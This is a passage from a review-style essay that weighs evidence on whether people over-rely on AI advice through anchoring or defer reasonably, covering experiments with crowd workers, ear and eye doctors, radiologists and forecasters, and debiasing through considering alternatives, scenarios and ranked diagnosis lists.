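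They could make a better reply by pointing to the randomisation. Every worker heard the same false claim and worked under all four time limits, so the claim alone can't explain why they rejected more flipped predictions when they had more time. However, the effect of time, if it is real, can also be explained by deliberate deference. Like the hurried pathologists, workers with less time have less evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

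The second experiment had 479 workers, including a group that never saw the AI's predictions. This time the researchers weakened the AI by withholding three useful facts, including hours of study, so that the workers would have information it lacked. They did not flip any of its predictions. The researchers again told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but it was right for 60 percent of the students. People working alone were right for 61.9 percent.

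The most informative cases are those in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. Workers without the AI got 61.8 percent of these right. Workers who saw its prediction and had 18 seconds for every student got 36.4 percent right. A third group had 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases and got 37.5 percent right, so the extra time made almost no difference. A fourth group, which had the same 25 seconds and also saw that the AI's confidence was low, got 43.8 percent right.

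Rastogi and colleagues say anchoring caused the fall from 61.8 percent. Collins answers that the workers could have avoided the fall only by ignoring the AI completely on those cases, which would have been unreasonable given what they knew. The researchers' own model supports him, because it defines anchoring as an exponent above 1 on the AI's output, and people who never see the output in effect use an exponent of 0. Comparing these people with the other groups shows that the AI had an influence, but not that the influence was too large.

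A worker who believed the 85 percent figure and knew that she was right about 62 percent of the time would expect the AI to be right in 78 percent of their disagreements, so she should have accepted its prediction unless she was unusually sure about a particular student. But when the AI made a wrong prediction with low confidence, the workers rejected it more than a third of the time. By this rough standard they did not trust the AI too much, although some of them were probably surer about some students than about others.

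The effect of the confidence label also looks more like deference than anchoring, because workers relied on the AI less once they learned that it was unsure. But they still did much worse than people working alone, which leaves some room for the anchoring view. The low-confidence predictions were right only about half the time, no better than chance, and a worker who knew that would have ignored them. The label was only the word "low", though, and people who had heard "85 percent" might have taken it to mean 70 percent. A label with the actual percentage would have been a better test.

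Workers were about as accurate overall with the AI's predictions as without them. In every group that saw the predictions, accuracy over all 40 students was between 61 and 61.9 percent.

### Evidence that people move too little

Collins suspects that if the AI had really been 85 percent accurate, people would have relied on it too little. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people could choose to use a model's forecasts and, in some groups, change them. Among those who chose the model, people who could adjust each forecast by a limited amount did about as well as the unadjusted model. People who could change ten of the forecasts made them worse.

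An experiment with doctors and a very accurate AI also supports this view. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images of eardrums, then diagnose the same images three months later with an AI's answer in view. For the main diagnosis, they chose one of two diseases or neither. The AI alone was right on 95 of the images. With its help, accuracy rose from 78.7 to 89.7 percent among professors, from 65.0 to 93.8 percent among senior residents, and from 54.4 to 86.6 percent among junior residents.

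Across 1,300 readings, the doctors corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between readings. The AI may have misled the doctor in the other 13.

The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9 percent of the resulting diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only 33 of those diagnoses (31.7 percent) were correct. The AI was wrong on five images, each read by 13 doctors, and the doctors accepted its wrong answer in 16 of those 65 readings. Therefore, at most 49 of the 104 answers they rejected were wrong, and at least 55 were right. If the doctors had accepted all 104, at least 55 of their diagnoses would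 have been correct instead of 33.

The improvement probably overstates what the AI contributed. The reading with AI always came second, so the doctors may have learned something between the two readings. The researchers also used only images on which two specialists had independently agreed, which would have removed many of the hardest ones. Finally, the AI was right 95 percent of the time. The results show that doctors gain by following a system that accurate, and would have gained more by following it more often, but they don't show how doctors would treat a less accurate one.

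In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Where people were better alone, the combination outperformed them by 0.46.

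In more than 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When a person with the final say on a yes-or-no question does worse than the AI alone, she must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent, so they would have gained four points by always following it. When the same researchers tested people on bird photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

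These averages support Collins, but they don't refute the experiments in which people followed wrong advice. Suppose the AI misjudges 27 of 100 hotel reviews. People catch 10 of these errors and accept the other 17 (over-reliance), and they also overrule 14 correct answers (under-reliance). They get 73 + 10 − 14 = 69 right.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents did nearly all the searching, screening and data extraction for this review, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact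 figures are less reliable than those from 2024.

### Doctors' notes in working clinics

Most of these experiments took place outside normal work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms and history and produced a report for the specialist, with one to three possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, so that they couldn't paste it into their notes.

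The researchers then trained a classifier on a sample of the specialists' notes to tell which patients had used the chatbot. It did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences when they compared history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering and treatment separately. They regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote.

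It is weaker evidence against anchoring. If the chatbot suggested asthma for one patient and bronchitis for another, and each specialist leaned towards the suggestion, the notes as a whole could still look much like those of unassisted specialists. To detect that, the researchers would have had to compare each diagnosis with the chatbot's suggestion for the same patient, both when the specialist had seen the suggestion and when they had not. Among patients who used the chatbot, they compared its reports with the specialists' notes, and the diagnoses agreed in 66.7 percent of cases. They did not make the same comparison for specialists who had not seen the suggestion, so we don't know how many of those diagnoses the specialists would have made anyway.

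The specialists did use the reports. Consultations were 28.7 percent shorter when the patient had used the chatbot alone, and 63 of the 111 specialists named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The trial therefore shows that AI advice can save time in a busy clinic without visibly changing what doctors write, though it doesn't show how they respond to a wrong suggestion.

### AI advice against other anchors

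If AI advice is useful information, it should help people who have already seen a misleading number. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day, which is about 9,900. They first said whether the answer was more or less than either 100 or 50,000, a number they were told had been generated at random.

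The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 among people with no AI (an anchoring index of 0.48), but by only about 2,000 among people who had to consult a chatbot before answering (an index of 0.04). Another group used a chatbot that gave no answers but asked questions to make them reflect, and the anchor's effect on this group was not significantly smaller than on people with no AI.

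The chatbot seems to have worked by giving people a better number to rely on. It gave no wrong answers in this experiment, so we don't know whether people would have followed those just as readily. Poor advice did mislead people in another of BIT's tasks, where the chatbot made them more susceptible to a decoy, an inferior option that sellers add to make an expensive one look attractive. The results are also uncertain because only 70 percent of those who had to consult the chatbot finished, compared with 94 percent of the group without AI. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, the dropouts could have greatly reduced or even reversed some of the anchoring results.

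In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate the market value of used cars from real online listings that showed the seller's price. Some people also saw a traffic light that an AI set to green, yellow or red depending on how fair the price was. The researchers concluded that the AI reduced the anchoring effect of unfair prices.

That conclusion comes from comparing fair prices with unfair ones. When the price was fair, people who saw the green light gave estimates about 1,900 euros closer to the listing price than people with no AI did. When it was unfair, people who saw the red light gave estimates about as far from the listing price as people with no AI did. The AI's clearest effect was therefore to move estimates closer to the listing price when that price was a good anchor.

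This was the right direction, because the AI's valuations of the fairly priced cars averaged only about 1,100 euros below their listings, while estimates from people without AI differed from the listings by about 5,500 euros. As Collins would expect, these people were making too little use of an informative number, the listing price. For the unfairly priced cars, the AI's valuations were about 4,200 euros below the listings, and estimates from people without AI already differed from the listings by about 5,300 euros, so the red light may have had little to correct.

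### How to tell bias from reasonable use

Moving towards advice that people know is random would be one sign of bias. BIT's participants without AI moved a long way towards such a number, and repeating the test with an AI recommendation would measure how much of the recommendation's influence comes from anchoring. If people had an anchoring index of 0.2 for risk scores they knew were random, compared with the 0.57 that Vaccaro and Waldo found for altered scores in the recidivism study, about a third of the movement would have nothing to do with trust in the program. Rastogi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted random predictions, but those people had read that the algorithm was accurate, so their trust may have been reasonable.

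Giving advice too much weight despite knowing its accuracy would also be evidence of bias. To test for this, an experimenter could tell people the AI's true accuracy, have them answer each question and state their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and then record when they switch. If their confidence is a good guide to how often they are right, someone facing an AI that is 85 percent accurate should switch to its answer when she is less than 85 percent sure of her own. In the model of Rastogi and colleagues, a person with an exponent of 2 on the AI's output would switch unless she was at least 97 percent sure. Switching when 90 percent sure would be evidence of anchoring, and refusing to switch when 70 percent sure would be evidence of giving the advice too little weight. The first student experiment asked for confidence only after the AI's prediction was on the screen.

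A third sign would be that advice still influences people after it has been discredited. A doctor could read an AI's diagnosis, then learn that the software had mixed up two patients and the diagnosis was for the other one. If she had only been deferring to the AI, her judgment should now match that of doctors who never saw the diagnosis. The selective accessibility account predicts that it won't because, as Haag and colleagues explain, the facts people recall while considering an anchor remain easy to recall after they reject it. Her belief about the AI's accuracy couldn't justify any remaining influence, because the diagnosis was never about her patient. The experimenter would still have to check that she believed the correction, which is harder if researchers have a reputation for misleading participants about the AI.

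## Why considering alternatives should help: evidence from psychology and forecasting

According to the selective accessibility account, people stay close to a first answer because the facts that fit it come to mind most easily. If so, making them think of facts against it should weaken its influence. Psychologists tested this idea long before anyone built it into AI software, mostly by asking people to argue against a number or a belief. The strategy often worked, but the experiments on anchoring were small, and people argued from their own knowledge. Forecasters who read alternatives written by someone else did not clearly benefit.

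### Arguing against the first answer

The consider-the-opposite strategy takes its name from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984). Lord and colleagues proposed that several biases share a cause, which is that people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments, with 150 people, studied how people judge new evidence on a social issue and how they test a first impression of someone's personality. In the first, people with strong views on capital punishment evaluated research on whether it deters murder. Some had to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair as possible did. Materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also reduced bias.

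Those participants were defending beliefs they already held. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) applied the strategy to a number that somebody else had suggested. An experimenter posing as a customer took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience, and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. The experts, who could inspect the car, then estimated its value. Before half of them gave their estimates, the customer said that a friend considered the price too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and asked for reasons against the price.

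Without the extra question, experts valued the car at 3,563 marks on average after the high price and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. With the question, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. The suggested prices were 2,200 marks apart, so the anchoring index (calculated from averages instead of medians) fell from 0.47 to 0.16.

That is a reduction of two-thirds, but each average comes from only 15 experts. The reported statistics imply a confidence interval for the reduction from about 20 to about 1,370 marks. The question probably helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

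The experts also learned from the question that a friend disagreed with the price, and in which direction. An expert who simply took the friend's opinion into account would have moved his estimate the same way without thinking of any arguments. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer consider the related possibility that experts were too polite to contradict a customer until he invited criticism. They point out that nobody risks offending an owner by valuing his car above his own figure, yet the question also raised the estimates that followed the low price. This answers the point about politeness well, but it doesn't rule out the friend's influence. They also found that experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to value the car lower, but the correlation (−0.39) was not quite significant, and there was no such pattern for the low price.

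In their second experiment, 31 students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. Each student first compared one of these chances with 80 percent and the other with 20 percent. The researchers told them that a mechanism like a wheel of fortune had picked these numbers. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none. The table shows how many standard deviations the average estimates were from the overall average for the question.

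| Arguments listed | After 80 percent | After 20 percent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| For the event | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Against the event | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

Listing arguments changed the students' estimates but did not remove the effect of the anchor. Students who listed the same kind of argument still gave higher estimates after an anchor of 80 percent than after one of 20 percent, and this gap did not differ significantly between the three groups. The anchor and the arguments seem to have had separate effects that added together.

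If so, considering the opposite adds a second influence against the anchor rather than restoring the judgment a person would have made without it. That influence may be too weak or too strong. The car experts' arguments were too weak to cancel the anchor completely, while the students' may have been too strong. Students who saw 80 percent and argued against the event ended at −0.26, below the 0.12 of those who saw 20 percent and argued for it. With only about ten students in each cell of the table, that reversal could be chance. In an experiment by Chapman and Johnson (1999), which Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer describe, the two influences roughly cancelled. People compared a Republican's chance of winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The digits had no significant effect on those who then gave a reason against the number.

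Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer acknowledge that the strategy can distort an accurate judgment. With AI advice, this would happen whenever people argued themselves out of a correct recommendation.

Arguments in favour of an anchor also seem to make it stronger. In the table, listing them raised the estimates after 80 percent from 0.37 to 0.89. An AI system that explains its recommendation supplies such arguments, but Nagendran and colleagues found that explanations did not increase the influence of recommended doses on intensive-care doctors. The effect may therefore be limited to arguments that people think of themselves.

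### How selective accessibility explains the result

According to the selective accessibility account, a mechanic who hears that the Opel should sell for 5,000 marks first thinks of things that would justify the price, such as clean bodywork and a smooth engine, so his own estimate is high. If the customer asks for reasons against that price, the mechanic also recalls that the car is ten years old and has done 160,000 kilometres. With both sets of facts in mind, he gives a lower estimate. If the customer had suggested 2,800 marks, the mechanic would have thought first of the car's faults, and the question would have reminded him of its merits.

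This account can also explain why the question lowered estimates by 433 marks when the price was high but raised them by only 263 when it was low. Experts gave an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low one. The average estimate across the experiment was 2,999 marks, so the low price of 2,800 probably looked reasonable to most experts, and they had trouble finding fault with it. A doctor could have the same trouble with an AI's diagnosis that is wrong but plausible, so the strategy may help her least when she most needs it.

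The selective accessibility theory is in doubt because researchers have failed to reproduce one of its main findings, though other evidence supports it. Bahník and Strack cite an experiment in which people who had little time to compare a value with the anchor took longer over their own estimate afterwards, possibly because they still had to recall the facts they needed. But considering the opposite could work even if the theory is wrong. On the adjustment account, an argument against the price gives the mechanic a reason to adjust further from that price than he otherwise would.

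### One plausible alternative, or ten

It is easy to argue against a price, but a diagnosis of pneumonia has no obvious opposite. Hirt and Markman, in *Multiple explanation* (1995), tested whether considering any plausible alternative would help. In three experiments, people explained how either one or two possible outcomes of an event might come about, then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a single outcome tends to make it seem more likely. Explaining a second one reduced this bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first, but only if people found it plausible. This suggests that an AI display could help by showing a rival diagnosis that doesn't directly contradict the first, but that a far-fetched alternative would be of little use.

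More alternatives are not necessarily better. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker showed this in *When debiasing backfires* (2002) for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. People found it hard to think of ten, and their hindsight bias increased, apparently because they took the difficulty as evidence that the actual outcome had been very likely.

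A doctor who has to list ten alternatives to an AI's diagnosis might run out of ideas after four and become more confident in the AI. This prediction extrapolates from hindsight to anchoring, and nobody in these experiments was using AI advice. But even a short list could be a problem, because experienced car experts thought of little more than one argument against a price that looked reasonable.

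Software could avoid the difficulty by supplying the alternatives, which might include one the doctor would never have thought of. But she could dismiss a second diagnosis without thinking about it, whereas a mechanic who states an argument against a price has at least considered that argument. She may also find a supplied diagnosis less convincing than one she came up with herself. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) cites research in which people found scenarios more plausible and were less overconfident when they had written the scenarios themselves.

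However, supplied material did reduce bias in the experiments by Lord and colleagues. None of the anchoring experiments described here compared generating alternatives with reading them, so it is unclear how much the car experts would have improved if they had read the arguments on a screen instead of generating them.

### Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

Business forecasting offers a more direct test of supplied alternatives. Companies often give forecasters scenarios, short accounts of how the future might develop, in the hope that reading about a good future and a bad one will stop them from being too sure of a single forecast. Goodwin and colleagues describe the earlier evidence for this as mixed. It includes Schoemaker's work on strategic decisions (1993) and an experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) on confidence and uncertainty in forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder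 rate. In a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol, people who read optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios became more confident in their sales forecasts, but the forecasts were no more accurate.

Goodwin and colleagues showed 68 business students graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand, stated how likely demand was to fall within 5 percent of their forecast, and decided how many units to produce. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in mild or strong language. For example, the optimistic scenario for one phone mentioned good reviews, and the pessimistic one mentioned a dispute with the supplier of a key part. The researchers had created all the demand figures by adding random noise to 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

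The scenarios made the forecasts worse. The average error was 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with the mild ones and 23.4 with the strong ones. A standard forecasting program had an average error of 10.7.

The scenarios also did not make the students less overconfident. In every group, the students' answers about the 5 percent range implied that they expected demand to vary with a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 units, but the true figure was 12.5 for half of the products and 25 for the rest.

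Production decisions were also worse with scenarios. Expected sales under the students' plans were 665 units without scenarios, compared with 628 and 643 with them. When the researchers recalculated the decisions using the program's forecasts instead of the students' own, the groups no longer differed significantly, which suggests that the students' poor forecasts caused the difference.

To find out why the forecasts got worse, Goodwin and colleagues looked at the last point on each graph. For the less noisy products, if the last week's demand was 10 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units, and students with scenarios raised them by about 15. The variation was random, so neither group should have raised them. The researchers concluded that students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the other. In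 a later talk, *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, Gönül, Goodwin and Önkal (2020) added that the optimistic scenario gave people a justification for treating a rise as a sign of better times.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of errors. They did not observe which scenario the students read more carefully or ask which one they believed. Another explanation fits the same data. Both scenarios described something that could change demand, so reading them may have convinced students that demand was no longer stable and that the latest movement was the start of a trend.

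The experiment may also understate how useful scenarios are. The correct answer was 125 only because the researchers' formula ignored the events the scenarios described. A manager who hears about a dispute with a supplier has good reason to change her forecast. But if the students had only been responding to such information, their errors would not have followed the last point on the graph so closely.

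The students had no recommended forecast to start from, so this experiment can't show whether alternatives weaken the influence of a recommendation. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) used a design much closer to AI advice, giving people a statistical model's forecast along with an optimistic scenario, a pessimistic one, both or neither. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, a set of conference slides by Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), reports that people in that study adjusted the model's forecast less when they had scenarios, which means they stayed closer to the recommendation.

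This is the opposite of what a designer trying to reduce anchoring would want. One possible reason is that placing the model's forecast between a good scenario and a bad one makes it look like a sensible middle position. Smaller adjustments may still have been an improvement, because statistical forecasts are often better than people's own. The summary also needs some caution, because in the same slides Önkal and colleagues list reduced overconfidence among the findings of the 2019 experiment, but the published article reports no such reduction.

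An alternative can also change how people interpret the option beside it. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to make a forecast assuming a particular scenario came true. Forecasts for the best case were more positive when people had also seen the worst case, and forecasts for the worst case were more negative when they had also seen the best case. The second scenario should have made no difference, because it described a different future. If diagnoses work the same way, a mild one could look milder next to a severe one, even though the patient's symptoms are the same.

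Scenarios have worked better when people had to choose a plan than when they had to estimate a number. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the future either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that would perform well across the range of possible futures, seemingly mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

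The two results are compatible. Someone choosing a fishing policy needs to know what could go wrong, even if it is unlikely. Someone estimating next week's demand needs the most likely figure, and a vivid account of an unlikely event can distract from it. Consistent with this distinction, Millard (2026), in *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, recommends scenarios for explaining specific risks around a central forecast, which is different from improving the forecast itself. Much AI advice in medicine involves both kinds of task, since a doctor has to judge which disease is most likely and also decide which unlikely ones are dangerous enough to test for.

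### Ophthalmologists and a prototype

*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to clinical AI. The researchers worked with eye doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, who screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina. An AI system marks possible lesions on ten images per patient and labels each image green, yellow or red. The researchers interviewed seven of the doctors and watched three of them at work. When every image was green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. One doctor recalled a green image that contained a large tumour, which the system was not designed to detect.

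The researchers then built a prototype with three changes and showed it to six doctors. The prototype hid the AI's findings until the doctor had examined the images, asked doctors who found an abnormality to write down their reasons, and included a version of considering the opposite. If the doctor found nothing but the AI had marked something, the prototype showed her the AI's finding after she entered her diagnosis.

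Four of the six doctors thought this last feature would help most in making sure they missed nothing. They worried about time mainly with the other two. Without the coloured labels, they would have to examine every image as if it were new. At the speeds the researchers observed, that could add up to 100 seconds for each patient whose images were all green. One doctor rejected written reasons outright because they would slow everything down. Some also disliked having the AI check their work, and one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive.

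Three of the six doctors believed the prototype would improve their diagnoses but slow them down. The other three could not imagine their diagnoses becoming any more accurate. All six thought it could help train inexperienced colleagues.

The car experts had to think of arguments against a number that someone had suggested to them. The prototype's version of "considering the opposite" is quite different. It would show eye doctors the AI's finding as a challenge to their own conclusion, without prompting them to argue against the AI. This could help a tired doctor who has overlooked a lesion. But the AI's most common error was to mark harmless pigment as a lesion, and in those cases the feature would challenge a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. If the doctor and the AI both missed something, the prototype would only show her that the AI had found nothing either.

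Bach and colleagues did not measure how the prototype affected diagnoses. Their interviews can show which designs doctors might accept, but not which ones work. That difference matters because the business students in the forecasting experiment rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts, even though their forecasts were worse than those of students who had no scenarios.

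## Ranked lists and prediction sets: do more options loosen the pull of the first?

Doctors write a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, partly to avoid settling on the first idea too soon. An AI system can produce such a list as easily as a single answer. In the most direct clinical test, readers given a list followed a wrong first answer more often, although the list may not have been the cause. We would expect the opposite if a supplied list worked like the arguments that the car experts had to think of.

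### Five ranked diagnoses against one

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several formats for AI advice on 101 radiologists from the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing an answer instead of choosing from a menu. One group of 24 worked without AI. Another 24 saw a single diagnosis from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with little or no explanation. A third group of 30 saw the model's five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification, and the remaining 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The wrong diagnoses came from GPT-4 itself, whereas the errors in the mammography experiment were planted.

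| What radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI (points) | Cases the model got right | How often they followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25.0 to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (first entry), 80% (any entry) | 63.3 to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30.4% |

Only the reasoning improved accuracy significantly. In the last column, the first entry of the list counts as the model's answer. The higher figure in each range comes from cases where the model's explanation was also wrong.

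The first diagnosis on the list shown to radiologists was wrong for seven patients, and for three of them the right one was second. The third to fifth entries never added a right answer, so a list of two would have been as useful as a list of five.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. They cite research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. This effect could explain why radiologists rarely looked beyond the list, but not why so many of them chose its first entry over the other four. They may have trusted the model's ranking. Or the first diagnosis may have looked stronger beside four weaker ones, much as people shown a best-case scenario made more positive forecasts when they had also seen the worst case. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

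### Was the list to blame?

GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format, so it made mistakes on different patients. The single diagnosis was wrong for five patients, the list's first entry for seven, and the reasoned diagnosis for four. The list's mistakes may also have been more tempting to accept.

This matters because Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as following the model whenever the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake without AI. Suppose that 55 percent of radiologists working alone would have given the list's wrong first answers, but only 10 percent would have given the wrong single diagnoses. If 70 percent then gave the wrong answer with the list and 28 percent with the single diagnosis, the list would have misled 15 percent of radiologists and the single diagnosis 18 percent, so the list would have done no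 extra harm. The group without AI saw the same patients, so counting how often its members gave those wrong diagnoses would show whether this happened.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for the problem by keeping only the patients for whom the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these patients, accuracy was 77.6 percent without AI, 89.6 percent with one diagnosis, 95.8 percent with the list and 94.0 percent with the reasoning. The list, previously the least useful format, became the most useful. They report no significant advantage for the reasoning in this analysis.

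But the model was probably right about every patient in this comparison. The percentages and group sizes suggest that only eight patients were left. If the model's first answer had been wrong for even one of them, and 80 percent of the radiologists had followed it, accuracy with the list could not have been higher than 90 percent. The comparison therefore suggests that a list does no harm when the model is right, but it can't show whether a list makes a wrong first answer harder to reject.

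A second analysis kept all the patients and adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The list still came last. With the reasoning, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.8 times as high as with the list and about 1.7 times as high as with one diagnosis. However, the paper's default is to count a list as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in it, so the adjustment may not have accounted for the three patients whose right diagnosis was second on the list.

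The high rate of following wrong answers is a good reason to be careful with ranked lists, but it doesn't show that ranking caused the errors. A better experiment would show some doctors a wrong diagnosis alone and others the same wrong diagnosis at the top of a list. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design with part of this control. For each type of AI support, the researchers picked ten visual puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. This makes the AI equally accurate in every format, but its errors can still fall on harder puzzles in one format than in another. The breast-imaging experiment with residents avoided this problem by pairing each case with both a right and a wrong estimate.

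The step-by-step reasoning succeeded without offering any alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues believe it helped radiologists spot the model's errors, and it may have, compared with the list. But radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning (30.4 percent) as with a single diagnosis whose explanation was also wrong (30.6 percent). Its advantage over the single diagnosis seems to have had other causes, including the model being right about one more patient.

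The radiologists took part in late 2025, but the version of GPT-4 dated from February 2024. Newer models should put the right diagnosis first more often, and Spitzer and colleagues think lists may suit a more accurate model. Doctors would then see fewer wrong first answers, though they might follow each one just as readily. Asking doctors which format they prefer is unlikely to show which works best, since the radiologists rated all of them about equally helpful.

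### What AI lists do to doctors' own lists

A doctor deciding which tests to order needs several possible diagnoses. An AI's list could help her by adding to her own, even if it doesn't change her first choice. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, studied this in an early experiment with 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. The physicians read 16 case descriptions and had two minutes for each to list up to three diagnoses, starting with the most likely. Half of the physicians also saw ten diagnoses from an AI system. The right diagnosis was among the ten in only eight of the cases.

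Of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw the AI's list, 70.2 percent were on it, compared with 55.1 percent for physicians who had not seen it. Seeing the list therefore raised the share by about 15 percentage points (confidence interval 8.9 to 21.4). That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the 975 diagnoses were independent, although they came from only 22 people.

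The difference was 10.2 points for the physicians' first diagnoses, 17.6 for their second and 18.6 for their third. The AI's list seems to have affected what else they considered more than what they thought most likely. Designers would want roughly this effect from alternatives, if the list is good.

When the AI's list did not include the right diagnosis, 56 percent of the diagnoses given by physicians who saw the list were on it. The figure was about 15 points lower among physicians who had not seen the list, so most of the matches were mistakes that physicians would have made anyway. The same possibility makes the radiologists' behaviour hard to interpret. The other 15 points reflect harm from the list, because physicians could give only three diagnoses and used some of them on the AI's wrong suggestions.

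Most of the residents and senior physicians said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the AI's list, while most interns said they had looked at the list soon after reading the case. The list's effect on senior physicians was smaller, at under 10 points, and not significant. Their initial judgments or greater knowledge may have protected them, but with so few physicians, the difference between the groups could also be chance.

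In a larger study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google developed for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, two to each case. Both clinicians first wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and medical reference works, and the other could use these and also question AMIE.

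| | Right diagnosis first on the list | Right diagnosis among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped clinicians include the right diagnosis in their lists much more than it helped them rank it first. Clinicians with AMIE ranked it first hardly more often than those with a search engine. Clinicians using AMIE added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, while those using search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. The clinicians who used AMIE had started with somewhat worse lists, so they had more room to improve.

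Lists also became longer, from an average of 6.4 diagnoses without help to 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but it can also lead to more tests. Specialists in McDuff and colleagues' study rated the lists as more appropriate with AMIE than with search, so clinicians were not just adding guesses.

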